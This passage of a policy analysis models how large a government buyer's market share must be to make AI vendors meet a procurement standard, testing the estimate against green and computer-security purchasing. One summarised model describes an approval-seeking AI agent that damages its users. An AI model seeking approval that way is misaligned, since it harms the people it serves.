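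Customers may also simply swap vendors. Suppose that 30 per cent of vendors already meet a requirement and that the demanding buyers hold 10 per cent of the market. Those buyers can move all their orders to the compliant vendors while other customers move to the rest, and no vendor has to change anything. Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2015), in *Is Environmental Policy by Public Procurement Effective?*, conclude that green purchasing has limited potential as environmental policy and can even be counterproductive. They consider it crucial that the standard go beyond the technology that polluting firms already have. An AI buyer should therefore find out how many vendors already pass a proposed test before making it a minimum requirement, because a standard that most vendors already meet is easy to introduce but changes little.

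### When vendors differ

Danilina and Trionfetti's *Carrot and Stick* compares green purchasing with an emissions tax in a model of a whole economy whose firms differ in productivity. Each firm can use an ordinary ("brown") technology or a green one with higher fixed and running costs. Consumers can't tell green products from brown ones, but the government can, and it reserves a fraction of its purchases for green ones. In the simulations, adopting the green technology raises a firm's fixed costs by 25 per cent and its running costs by 5 per cent, and cuts its emissions per unit by 10 per cent.

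The most productive firms switch to green production because they sell enough to spread the extra fixed cost. Less productive firms don't switch, and the least productive leave the market. As the government reserves more of its spending for green products, more firms switch and more of the least productive close. This lowers emissions even though no private customer has asked for a green product, but it also reduces households' purchasing power.

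Danilina and Trionfetti derive no minimum government share. The reserved money has to go to green firms, so even a small sum can be attractive if only a few firms divide it. They also exclude cases in which every firm is green or every firm is brown, so coexistence is partly an assumption. The paper's only threshold is for the tax, which must be high enough to make green production cheaper than brown. In the version where emissions per unit are inversely proportional to productivity, the simulation's values give a threshold of 0.05/0.10, or 0.5 per unit of emissions.

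In a later policy brief, *Green Public Procurement v.s. Environmental Taxation*, Danilina and Trionfetti (2019) report that, for each unit of purchasing power lost, green public purchasing reduced environmental damage 6.7 times as much as an environmental tax, but that the tax achieved a total reduction 1.8 times as large.

In *Carrot and Stick*, opening trade between countries whose governments buy green products to different degrees raises purchasing power in the country that buys more of them, but in the brief it lowers it. Neither result can safely be used to predict how allied governments would share the costs of an AI standard.

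Large AI vendors have an advantage similar to that of productive firms. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year would cost a vendor earning $68 billion 0.03 per cent of its revenue, and one earning $100 million 20 per cent. At a 40 per cent margin, the large vendor will comply to keep a customer that provides 0.07 per cent of its revenue, while the small vendor will comply only for customers that provide at least half of its revenue. A fixed-cost requirement can therefore shift business towards the largest developers even if smaller ones make their products just as carefully.

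### Coexistence and tipping

In the model of identical vendors, a market can remain partly compliant indefinitely because each vendor that complies leaves less of the demanding buyers' money for the others. If a buyer makes up 1 per cent of the market, compliance costs 2 per cent of revenue and only a tenth of vendors comply, each earns extra profit of 4 per cent of revenue before that cost, so more join. If half comply, each earns only 0.8 per cent, and some give up. The share of vendors that comply therefore settles at one fifth, where the extra profit equals the cost. Doubling the buyer's share doubles the number of compliant vendors, but there is no threshold beyond which all the others comply too.

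*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, finds that existing formal models of AI development largely concern winner-takes-all races, and points out that several advanced AI systems may instead coexist.

Tipping requires compliance to become more attractive as more vendors comply, which can happen if costs fall. Suppose that complying would cost the first vendor 5 per cent of its revenue, and that this cost falls linearly to 0.5 per cent when all vendors comply, because auditors gain experience and software tools become common. A buyer with 3 per cent of the market would then get 35 per cent of vendors to comply, while a buyer with 3.5 per cent would get all of them to comply. Once they all comply, the buyer's share could fall to 1.25 per cent before any vendor gained by dropping out.

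When private buyers copy the large buyer's standard, they can tip the market towards compliance only if their share of it grows faster than the number of compliant vendors. That might happen if banks waited until most vendors held a certificate and then all began to require it. If the copiers' share instead grows in direct proportion to the number of compliant vendors, each compliant vendor gets the same extra revenue however many others there are. The large buyer then needs a smaller share of the market to change vendors' behaviour, but compliant and non-compliant vendors still coexist.

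Shared standards can have a similar effect. Suppose two buyers each have 3 per cent of the market and require different tests, each of which costs a vendor 2 per cent of revenue. Each buyer persuades 60 per cent of vendors to comply. If both buyers accept the same test, their combined 6 per cent share exceeds the 5 per cent threshold and every vendor complies. The next buyer can also adopt a test more easily when most vendors have already passed it.

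Tipping can also occur when dissatisfied private customers run out of alternatives. The 9.5 per cent threshold is based on the assumption that a tenth of private sales would disappear even if every vendor complied. If customers leave only for vendors that don't comply, the loss shrinks as those vendors become fewer, and a buyer with about 2.7 per cent of the market can get every vendor to comply. Freely downloadable models from developers the buyer can't influence would keep the threshold closer to 9.5 per cent.

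In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) derives a tipping point from how customers talk to one another about two AI agents. One agent seeks its user's approval, while the other checks each request for harm and sometimes refuses. Users of the approval-seeking agent gradually learn from one another about the damage it does. Under certain assumptions about how readily people listen, the harm-checking agent almost certainly takes over once its adoption passes a critical level. Below that level, the community drifts back to the approval-seeking agent. The takeover also has to happen before the community exhausts a limited stock of resources, such as money or patience.

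In Lewis-Sandy's model, dominance is permanent, so if the audit measures the wrong harms, the community ends up worse off and can't return. This is a reason to be wary of tipping when designing a purchasing standard, because the mechanism that lets a buyer with a 3 per cent share move a whole market would also lock in a badly chosen test.

### Customers who check their developers

Several other studies use evolutionary game theory to examine whether discerning customers can make safety profitable for AI developers. In these models, customers and developers copy whichever strategies earn the most, so the mix of strategies changes over time. The models also give thresholds, but most of their customers are individuals and none is a government department.

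Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, let customers pay for a news source that identifies a safe or unsafe product correctly with probability *q*. Other customers always buy, never buy, or follow a free source that guesses. A developer earns *b* from each sale and pays *c* for safety. An informed customer buys a safe product with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*. It follows from these payoffs that safety pays once the share of informed customers exceeds

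c / [(2q − 1)b]

The share needed is again the ratio of cost to profit, but divided by a measure of how much better the information is than a coin toss. With a 90 per cent accurate source, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.1, the share is 31 per cent. At 70 per cent accuracy it would double to 62.5 per cent, and at 50 per cent no share of customers would be enough.

Once most products in the simulations are safe, paying for information seems wasteful and customers begin to buy without checking. Unsafe developers then return until checking becomes worthwhile again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also tried about 1.17 million starting mixes of strategies, of which 38.6 per cent ended with every developer unsafe and no customer buying. In simulations where people occasionally try a strategy at random, smaller populations could escape from that state.

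Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, study customers who deal with the same developer repeatedly, which is closer to a contract with renewals. A vigilant customer who discovers an unsafe product stops using it, so over *r* rounds the developer gets one round of business instead of *r*. Without penalties for unsafe products, the payoffs imply that vigilant customers must exceed a share of

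c / [b(1 − 1/r)]

if everyone else always buys. With the paper's values of *c* = 0.5, *b* = 4 and *r* = 10, that is about 14 per cent. With only two rounds it would be 25 per cent, because the developer would keep half its business before the customer could leave. Frequent renewal dates therefore give a buyer more leverage from the same budget. A fine of 0.1 for unsafe products lowers the 14 per cent to about 11, and a fine equal to the cost of safety removes the need for vigilant customers altogether.

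The cost of checking also has a large effect. In one set of simulations by Bashir and colleagues, developers soon became fully safe when checking was cheap. When each check cost an eighth of the customer's benefit from a safe product, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost a quarter, customers first stopped checking, then developers took advantage, and eventually almost nobody used the technology.

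A buyer can also rely on somebody else's checks. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models commentators who investigate developers on users' behalf. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models customers who buy only if the regulator has a good reputation. In its simulations, this kept regulators effective and developers behaving safely when regulation was cheap, but failed when regulation cost ten times as much. The purchasing equivalent is a buyer that accepts an outside certificate but is willing to stop accepting certificates from a careless certifier.

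An entire industry changes more easily in these models than in the model of identical vendors. Simulated customers who reject an unsafe product usually buy nothing, so safe developers don't compete for a fixed pool of redirected orders, and the reward for safety doesn't shrink as more developers become safe. Alalawi and colleagues suggest letting customers choose between rival systems in future work. Large buyers mostly redirect their spending, which makes it more likely that only some vendors will comply. But a written standard obliges these buyers to keep checking after most products have become safe, which gives them an advantage over the simulated customers.

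### The assumptions that matter most

Some assumptions affect the threshold far more than others. The table starts from a compliance cost of 2 per cent of revenue, a 40 per cent margin and indifferent private customers, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Threshold share of the market |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% |
| Margin on extra sales is 85% | 2.4% |
| Margin on extra sales is 10% | 20% |
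| Private sales rise by 2% | 3.1% |
| Private sales fall by 2% | 6.9% |
| Private sales fall by 10% | 13.6% |
| The buyer's test is right 90% of the time | 6.3% |
| The buyer's test is right 70% of the time | 12.5% |

The thresholds in the last two rows use the accuracy factor from Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, and apply only if a vendor's lost order doesn't go to a competitor. If the buyer redirects its whole budget to vendors that pass, the thresholds fall to 5.6 and 8.8 per cent.

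Private customers' reaction is probably the most important unknown. Each percentage point of lost private sales raises the threshold by nearly a percentage point, and a buyer can't look up how large the loss would be. Vendors know more but have a reason to exaggerate it. A trial with a few private customers would give better evidence than a vendor's forecast. If the trial showed a large loss, the buyer could expect vendors to split their product lines or refuse to meet the standard.

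The assumption that vendors are alike matters nearly as much, because the threshold is the share at which complying pays for *every* vendor. One small vendor with high fixed costs can raise the threshold above any buyer's share, even if the developers with most of the market's sales would comply at a much lower share. A buyer concerned with the products most people use should calculate a separate threshold for each large vendor.

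The model also assumes that the buyer will leave. If an agency has 10 per cent of the market but could move only 30 per cent of its spending because it has built so much around its current vendor, the vendor stands to lose business worth only 3 per cent of the market. At a compliance cost of 2 per cent, that potential loss would lead 60 per cent of vendors to comply instead of all of them.

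## Testing the estimate against green procurement

The model's starting case, in which a buyer needs 5 per cent of the market to get every vendor to comply, uses invented numbers. Governments have bought computers, buildings and construction materials to environmental standards for more than thirty years, and their experience provides a rough check on the estimate. It is rough because few records include the buyer's market share, the cost of complying and the response of other customers, all for the same product.

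### Energy Star computers

In June 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that switch to a low-power sleep state when idle. Laptops already did this to save their batteries. According to Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012), desktop makers saw no demand for the feature, and one large manufacturer's marketing department told product developers not to bother with it.

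President Bill Clinton created some demand for energy-efficient computers with an order on 21 April 1993. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), gave agencies 180 days to start buying only microcomputers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star requirements. This was a minimum standard, but agency heads could grant exemptions case by case, for instance where compliant equipment cost significantly more. According to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, a technical report from the mid-1990s, federal agencies bought half a million microcomputers a year at the time, and 5 to 10 per cent of all computers sold in the US. The Defense Department bought half of the federal machines.

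Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues report in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that manufacturers paid little attention to the label until the order, then joined very quickly. By the end of 1994 all the major manufacturers were taking part, and buyers could choose from more than 2,000 qualifying models.

Sales changed more slowly. Koomey, Cramer and colleagues estimated in *Efficiency Improvements in U.S. Office Equipment* (1995) that compliant machines made up 15 per cent of PC sales in 1993, 26 per cent in 1994 and 38 per cent in 1995. For laser printers the figures were 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Even if every computer that federal agencies bought in 1994 complied, those purchases accounted for at most 10 of the 26 percentage points, so most compliant PCs went to customers the order didn't cover. By about 2000, compliant models made up at least 80 per cent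 of computer sales.

The order was not the only cause. Around the time Clinton signed it, about 20 manufacturers, including Apple and IBM, had already unveiled plans for compliant computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ALR Joining Makers of Energy-Wise Computers*. *Energy star computers* records that the first compliant products went on sale in June 1993, two months after the order. That is too little time to design a computer, so work on these products must have begun before the order. The order probably made such announcements much more frequent.

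Manufacturers told the EPA that they could add the feature to PCs and monitors at negligible cost to the purchaser, and Koomey and colleagues cite trade data showing that colour monitors sold for the same price with or without it. Even if the feature had added $5 to the cost of a $2,000 machine on which the maker earned a 10 per cent margin, complying would have cost only 0.25 per cent of revenue. The threshold share would then have been 2.5 per cent, well below the federal share. The manufacturers' response therefore fits the model, but this is an easy test, because a much smaller buyer might have got the same result.

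Many of the machines met the standard without saving any energy. The order required suppliers to ship them with the sleep feature switched on, but Koomey and colleagues reported that only a small fraction of compliant PCs arrived that way. They estimated that, under practices at the time, the feature was working on 10 per cent of compliant PCs. On those figures, fewer than 4 per cent of the PCs sold in 1995 would have gone to sleep (0.38 × 0.10). The figure for laser printers, nearly all of which had the feature working, was 90 per cent. The EPA also let manufacturers measure their own products, and nobody had independently verified the results. In October 1995 the agency tightened the label so that PCs and monitors had to ship with the feature on.

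Vendors could also keep selling both compliant and non-compliant computers, and federal agencies were still buying non-compliant ones four years after the order. Nextgov's *Pentium IIs noncompliant with EPA regs* (1997) reports that computers with Intel's Pentium II processor needed extra software or a special power strip to comply, and that some makers didn't supply these because of the added cost. One Air Force contract offered a compliant Pentium II computer from Compaq alongside a non-compliant one from Micron, under an exemption for advanced desktops.

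A buyer's effective market share shrinks when its own staff don't follow its standard. Under later rules, federal agencies were supposed to choose energy-using products of all kinds that either carried the Energy Star label or ranked in the most efficient quarter of the market. At first only about 20 per cent of purchases met this standard, according to Berkeley Lab (2002), a government research laboratory. A buyer picking models at random might have done as well. The Alliance to Save Energy, a US non-profit, estimates that the federal government accounts for 10 per cent of sales of such products. If a fifth of that spending follows the standard, the government's effective share is 2 per cent of the market.

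President George W. Bush tried this again in July 2001, when he told agencies to buy devices that use no more than one watt on standby or, failing that, the lowest level available. Harris and colleagues put the typical cost at between nothing and $1 per device. For most products, officials set the limit at the lowest level that left agencies a choice of at least three suppliers. They also published a list of low-standby models, which grew from 80 products by 6 manufacturers in January 2002 to nearly 1,500 by 27 a year later. Some of that growth must have come from firms reporting products they already made.

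Harris and colleagues forecast that after five years the policy would save federal agencies 230 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year and all US consumers nearly 4,000. About 94 per cent of the expected savings depended on spillover, which nobody had yet measured.

### Green buildings in California

In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) measured spillover by comparing cities that adopted a purchasing standard with similar cities that did not. Their data cover 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Some of these cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, and nine in ten of the purchasing rules named LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design). LEED is a certificate from the non-profit US Green Building Council, which awards points for features ranging from bicycle racks to the clean-up of polluted land. The rules did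 not apply to private developers.

Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would mix the rule's effect with differences that already existed. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a stand-in for residents' environmental tastes, and compared only cities in the same group. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. The two sets were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which the researchers had not used for matching. They made a separate comparison for cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did.

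| | Cities with a policy | Cities next to one |
|---|---|---|
| Cities compared | 26 with 180 others | 80 with 291 others |
| Extra private LEED projects per year of policy | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| As a share of the average city's eight-year total | about 30% | 12% |
| Extra accredited professionals per year of policy | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| As a share of the average city's eight-year total | 22% | 10% |

A project counts from the day its developer registers it for certification. Accredited professionals are architects, contractors and others who have passed an exam on LEED. In cities with a policy, local governments registered 0.56 more buildings a year, so there were nearly four extra private projects for each extra public one. The neighbouring cities had no such policy, so they help to rule out one rival explanation, that officials in cities with a policy gave private green projects easier permits.

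The evidence is weaker when each city serves as its own comparison. Simcoe and Toffel also tested whether private projects grew faster after a city adopted its policy than before. In the 26 cities, the estimates were positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the larger group of neighbours, they were statistically significant, but professionals there had begun seeking accreditation at a faster rate before the policies took effect. The estimated effect has also shrunk since an earlier version of the study. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a summary of that version, reported that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in cities with a policy.

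Simcoe and Toffel favour the explanation that private developers followed a rule that didn't bind them because it gave architects and contractors a reason to learn LEED. Developers had been waiting for these professionals to train, while the professionals had been waiting for customers, and the city guaranteed some work. Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. If publicity had alerted developers to LEED, the effect should have been larger where residents already had green tastes, and it was not. If public orders had made green building cheaper through scale or competition, the effect should have been largest in small cities with few suppliers, but it was no smaller in large ones.

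To test this, the researchers had to show both that professionals attract projects and that projects attract professionals. A plain correlation can't separate the two effects, so they used instrumental variables, which are outside influences that affect one side directly and the other only through the first. For the supply of professionals, they used green policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Architects and contractors often work that far from home, so a policy there could increase the number of trained people near a city without otherwise affecting its developers. Multiplying the number of nearby professionals by about 2.7 led to 0.56 more private projects per city, roughly double the estimate from the plain correlation.

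To estimate the effect of LEED projects on the number of accredited professionals, they used the number of new buildings of any kind, allowing for population, as a factor influencing the number of LEED projects. Each private LEED project led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. A deadlock of this kind is possible only if both links exist, but their existence doesn't prove that one occurred. The first result also depends on the assumption that distant policies affected developers only through professionals, but a developer who builds in several cities might have learned about LEED directly.

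Governments' share of the construction market was large by the standards of public purchasing. Simcoe and Toffel cite a 2003 estimate by Marron that federal, state and local governments account for 26 per cent of spending on maintenance and repair construction, the highest share of any industry except munitions. A single city government's share of local building must usually have been smaller. Cities in the sample averaged 0.3 local-government LEED projects and 1.64 private ones, so local governments accounted for about 15 per cent of these projects.

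Compliance added roughly $30,000 in design and paperwork costs to a typical project of 50,000 square feet, or 0.3 per cent of the total if construction cost $200 per square foot. That excludes any spending on better materials. Certified buildings also had rents 3 to 5 per cent higher in the studies that Simcoe and Toffel cite, so private customers had something to gain, which lowers the threshold share. The cities seem to have started a market that developers already had reason to join, which is easier than persuading vendors to absorb a cost. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a government test that leads evaluators to train and then sell their services to banks and hospitals.

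### Recycled products and federal contractors

*The Greener, the Better* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) examines what happens inside companies that win green contracts. It studies a US programme that requires agencies to buy certain products, from building materials to office paper, with as much recycled content as practicable. Products must meet a minimum percentage, and agencies favour those that exceed it. The programme covers about $88 billion of purchases a year, around a sixth of federal procurement.

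The researchers linked contract records to the accounts and greenhouse-gas emissions of 1,023 publicly traded companies between 2007 and 2019. Of these, 356 won at least one green contract. The researchers compared how each winner changed after its first green contract with how companies that never won one changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the contracts. Before the first contract, the two groups' emissions relative to size had moved in parallel.

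Afterwards, winners' emissions per dollar of assets fell by about 5 per cent relative to the other companies, and the effect was clear from the second year. Revenue per employee rose by about 10 per cent, but this took several years. Winners also spent more of their revenue on research and development. Emissions fell by 13 per cent among winners with above-average revenue from green contracts and by 4.6 per cent among the rest. This is what one would expect if companies respond to the buyer's share of their revenue.

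Total emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Winners' assets grew faster than other companies' both before and after the first contract, and a company whose assets outgrow its emissions will look cleaner on this measure even if its factories haven't changed. The 5 per cent estimate is also not statistically significant without an adjustment for differences between sectors.

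Green contracts brought the average winner $12.9 million a year, or 0.04 per cent of its total revenue of $30.9 billion. (The average includes years without a green contract, so the share was higher for active suppliers.) At a 40 per cent margin, those sales would earn about $5 million, which seems too little to pay for a 5 per cent improvement across a company of that size. Winners may have expected much larger orders later, or the changes may have cost almost nothing. Something else, such as a new product line, may also have led companies both to win contracts and to become cleaner.

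Chiappinelli and colleagues found no evidence that the programme favoured companies that were already greener. If it did not, federal money did not shift market share towards cleaner vendors, and the improvement came from companies adapting. This agrees with the productivity studies, in which change inside firms usually outweighs shifts in market share between them. But the comparison covers only listed companies and follows each one separately, so it would miss small suppliers that closed or lost their customers. The winners were also larger, with average assets of $86 billion against $40 billion for the other companies.

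The study also found no sign of the crowding out that Marron had warned of. After the first contract, winners' sales to non-federal customers rose, while their federal sales of ordinary products fell. However, the two groups had not followed parallel trends on this measure before the contract, and Chiappinelli and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

Rohrer (2026), in *Its not easy being green*, compared nearly six million federal contracts from 2007 to 2024 and found that green ones cost 18 to 43 per cent more than similar contracts without green requirements. They also had more delays and modifications. The premium fell as experience grew and rose with the complexity of the rules.

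A higher price can make up for a small buyer share. Suppose a vendor has a 40 per cent margin and compliance costs 2 per cent of its revenue. If it can charge the government 20 per cent extra and keep all of it as profit, it breaks even at a buyer share of 3.3 per cent instead of 5. If the premium only covers higher running costs, the threshold stays at 5 per cent. An AI buyer with a small budget could offer a higher price for a compliant model, but it should expect to pay the most in the first few contracts.

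### Cleaning contracts in Sweden

Green criteria have achieved less for Swedish public bodies. In *Using public procurement to implement environmental policy*, Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues (2015) examined 337 competitions for indoor cleaning contracts in 2009 and 2010. They found 28 environmental criteria, covering areas such as chemicals, vehicles and environmental management systems, and studied whether these affected which firms bid.

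The environmental criteria had at best a weak effect on whether firms bid and on the number of bids, for both small and large suppliers. But public bodies were more likely to disqualify a bid when they set conditions on chemicals or required an environmental management system.

This could mean that most cleaning firms already met the criteria. The disqualifications suggest that some firms may instead have bid without adapting, either because they hoped to pass anyway or because they didn't understand what the buyer wanted. The researchers did not observe how firms cleaned before and after, so they can't say how much firms adapted. They also don't give the public sector's share of the cleaning market. Their result is still a reason not to judge a standard by whether vendors keep bidding. An AI buyer would learn more by recording how many bidders failed each condition and how many of those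 later offered a product that passed.

### Buy Clean and the advantage of size

In Buy Clean, a US programme that began in 2021, the public share was far larger. Federal agencies were to favour concrete, steel, asphalt and flat glass made with lower carbon emissions. Public bodies buy about half of all concrete and a quarter of all steel in the US, according to an August 2026 essay by Francesca Chiaradia in the economics publication ProMarket. The figure for concrete is well above Marron's 26 per cent, probably because roads and bridges use so much concrete.

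In the first year, suppliers published more than 23,800 additional environmental product declarations, which state the emissions from making a product. For 153 companies, these were their first. The government helped with the cost, using part of the roughly $4.5 billion that Congress had provided for the programme. Because a declaration records emissions without necessarily lowering them, the count shows that suppliers quickly changed their reporting, but not how much cleaner their materials became.

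Chiaradia worries mainly about competition. A national producer can spread the cost of preparing declarations over many projects, while a family-owned concrete plant may have only a few public contracts to cover it. Large firms can also buy the capacity they need. Heidelberg Materials paid about $600 million for Giant Cement in 2024, and in 2025 CRH agreed to pay $2.1 billion for a supplier of ingredients for lower-carbon cement. Both companies presented the purchases as investments in low-carbon production.

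This is an argument about likely effects, and Chiaradia says researchers still need to test it. The industry had been consolidating for decades before Buy Clean. Still, the concern matches the model, in which fixed compliance costs favour large vendors whether or not their products are better.

President Donald Trump ended the federal programme on his first day back in office in January 2025, but about a dozen states kept their own rules. Suppliers that sell in several states may now have to meet a different standard in each, without federal money for declarations. A vendor deciding whether to invest in compliance has to allow for the chance that the standard will disappear within four years. If a compliance system costs $10 million to build and earns $3 million a year, the vendor needs just over three years to recover the cost and loses money if the buyer drops the requirement after two.

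### Buyer shares across the cases

The table gives the buyer's share of the market unless it says otherwise.

| Case | Buyer share | Cost of complying | Could vendors split the line? | Did private buyers follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star computers | 5–10% | Negligible at first | Yes, and some sold both kinds | Yes, within a few years |
| One-watt standby | About 10% for energy-using products in general | $0–1 per device | Yes, by model | Forecast, not measured |
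| LEED in California | 26% for all levels of government; less for one city | About $30,000 per typical project, plus materials | Yes, building by building | Yes, by about 30% |
| Recycled products | Unknown; 0.04% of the average winner's revenue | Unknown; green contracts in general cost 18–43% more | Yes, by product | Private sales rose, but the cause is unclear |
| Swedish cleaning | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, by site | Not measured |
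| Buy Clean | About 50% of concrete, 25% of steel | Unknown; partly fixed | Yes, by product | Not measured |

Only Energy Star and LEED have both a figure for the buyer's market share and a measured private response. In those two cases, private customers followed a buyer with somewhere between 5 and 26 per cent of the market. Complying cost little in both, and private customers saved on electricity or earned higher rents. The cases therefore support the fairly narrow claim that a buyer with 5 to 10 per cent of a market can be large enough when the change is almost free and other customers benefit from it. Neither case shows a small buyer getting an industry to accept an expensive change that other customers dislike.

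The green cases also don't test a market share as small as the US government's in AI. Government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, below every market share in the table. Under the model, such a buyer could still succeed with a requirement that is very cheap to meet, but the green cases can't confirm this.

The sample probably makes purchasing standards look more effective than they are. Researchers can study a programme only if it lasted long enough and attracted enough suppliers to leave data, and much of the evidence on Energy Star comes from the agencies and laboratories that promoted it. Five of the six cases are American. In all or nearly all of the cases, suppliers could have sold one version to the government and another to everyone else, yet private customers still bought the compliant version where it saved or earned them money. An AI buyer can't count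 on private customers doing the same if its requirement makes the model slower or more likely to refuse requests.

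## Testing the estimate against security and accessibility procurement

Green purchasing worked best where complying was cheap and other customers also wanted the result. Software is a closer comparison for AI, because a vendor can copy an improvement to every customer or withhold it at almost no cost. The US government has set security conditions for software since the 1980s. Its first attempt, the Defense Department's "Orange Book", helped make basic protections common in commercial operating systems but failed to create a lasting market for highly secure ones.

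### What the Orange Book asked for

In the late 1960s the US military began to share large computers among many users, some of whom lacked clearance for the secrets on the machine. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to keep a mission secret from people using the same computer. In a 1970 report, experts warned that no available system could do this safely. The Air Force tried to pay for one that could, but the funding had collapsed by 1976.

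*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the department then decided that it would publish criteria and rate the products that computer makers sold to everyone, instead of commissioning secure systems. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic-intelligence agency, published the criteria in August 1983, in an orange cover. Lipner had reviewed them beforehand.

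The level descriptions below follow the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a committee report on US computer security. The 1990 ratings come from its chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*. The last column is the sum of Lipner's yearly figures, which count new versions of the same product separately.

| Level | What it required | Systems rated by October 1990 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
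|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Keeps users out of one another's data | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, finer control over access, a log of security events | 13 | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data, with access rules that users can't override | 3 | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules, and a design that resists penetration | 2 | 6 |
| B3 | A small, tamper-proof core that checks every access | 0 | 5 |
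| A1 | The same functions as B3, with formal methods to verify the design | 1 | 4 |

(A lowest level, D, was for systems that failed to reach C1.)

The largest step is from C2 to B1. At C2, access control is discretionary, meaning the owner of a file decides who may read it. At B1, it is mandatory, meaning the file carries a label such as "Top Secret" and the system stops even the file's owner from copying the contents into a file that people with only Secret clearance can read.

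The centre's staff expected vendors to earn a C2 rating with their existing products, treat B1 as "training wheels", and then do the important work at B2 and above. They assumed commercial customers would also want mandatory controls. But 60 of the 76 evaluations over fifteen years were at C2 or B1, and only 15 were higher.

### Slow and unpredictable ratings

Many vendors had helped shape the criteria and thought they knew what a rating would take. A 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF, a program that controls access to mainframe computers, as an example of C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1 because, according to discussions at the time, it didn't guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the machine too much, but a competing product, ACF2, included it and earned C2.

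The final criteria contained no examples, so evaluators had to decide what phrases such as "named objects" covered. They argued with vendors about this in an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries. The Orange Book asked for little documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents. Vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, although the vendors' own developers didn't work from them. A former vendor employee told Lipner that evaluators required special protection for a computer that ran only administrative software, even though no untrusted user or program could reach it.

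By 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year, and the National Research Council found that its evaluators often had little experience building complex systems. Vendors took three to six years to develop a product, yet they often received its rating after they had replaced it. AI developers release new models far more often, so an evaluation that took a year would be of little use to an AI buyer.

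The government paid for the evaluations, and vendors paid to prepare for them. The National Research Council recommended charging vendors for the evaluations as well, because the government's budget couldn't grow when more vendors applied. It proposed an independent body with a budget of $15–20 million, funded partly by subscriptions from computer users so that the evaluators would not depend on vendors.

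### A requirement that agencies often ignored

With so few rated products on sale, the government tried to increase demand. In July 1987 a federal security committee issued a policy known as "C2 by '92". The policy gave agencies and their contractors until 1992 to install C2 protections on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information, according to the National Research Council. Lipner describes a narrower policy that covered only national-security information.

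The policy's scope soon narrowed. The Computer Security Act of 1987 and a presidential directive of July 1990 confined the NSA to classified and national-security systems. Responsibility for other sensitive information went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose entire computer security programme had a budget of $2.5 million in 1990. NIST had agreed not to create competing ratings, and it didn't evaluate products itself.

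Agencies were also inconsistent about asking for security. The council's committee collected 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989, 10 from the Defense Department and 20 from civilian agencies. Thirteen specified security standards from the NSA's centre or the standards institute. Five of those thirteen were defence requests, and three of the five named no Orange Book level. Only six requests required an audit log, and five stated no security requirements.

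Agencies could drop even a written requirement before awarding a contract. An Air Force purchasing office dropped the C2 security requirement from a request for personal computers because no available machines met it. Vendors sometimes challenged strict requirements, arguing that they limited competition, and some agencies made security an optional feature that didn't count when they evaluated bids. The committee concluded that the lack of a rating had not noticeably hurt sales.

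In 1985, Sybase began work on Secure Server, a database designed to meet the B1 security rating, and released it in February 1990. The Air Force adopted it for a system that tracks airlifts around the world, although the NSA hadn't yet published the criteria for rating databases. The Air Force was likely to have used the product for a year before it saw any official evaluation. Sybase took a risk by building to unfinished criteria, but it showed that a vendor could win a military customer without a rating.

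### How large a buyer the government was

The federal share of the computer market had fallen long before the Orange Book. *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* records that business use far outweighed government use by the mid-1960s, although the government still dominated the market for high-performance machines. In 1991 the National Research Council wrote that customers outside the classified world made up the bulk of the market, though it gave no federal percentage. It added that major vendors often earned half or more of their revenue abroad.

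The Energy Star evidence allows a rough estimate of the federal government's share of a computer vendor's revenue. In the mid-1990s federal agencies bought 5 to 10 per cent of the computers sold in the US. If a vendor made the same proportion of its US sales to federal agencies and earned half its revenue abroad, the government would have provided 2.5 to 5 per cent of its total revenue. The Defense Department, which bought about half of the federal machines, would have provided 1.3 to 2.5 per cent. These figures are for personal computers, so they may understate the government's share of larger, shared systems.

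The share that could influence a vendor was smaller still, because many agencies didn't enforce the standard. If only 13 in 30 purchases had depended on the standard, as in the 1989 sample, the government's effective share would have been 1.1 to 2.2 per cent of the vendor's revenue. At a 40 per cent margin, a vendor with $1 billion of revenue could justify spending about $4–9 million a year to comply. That might pay for access controls and paperwork, but probably not a redesigned operating system.

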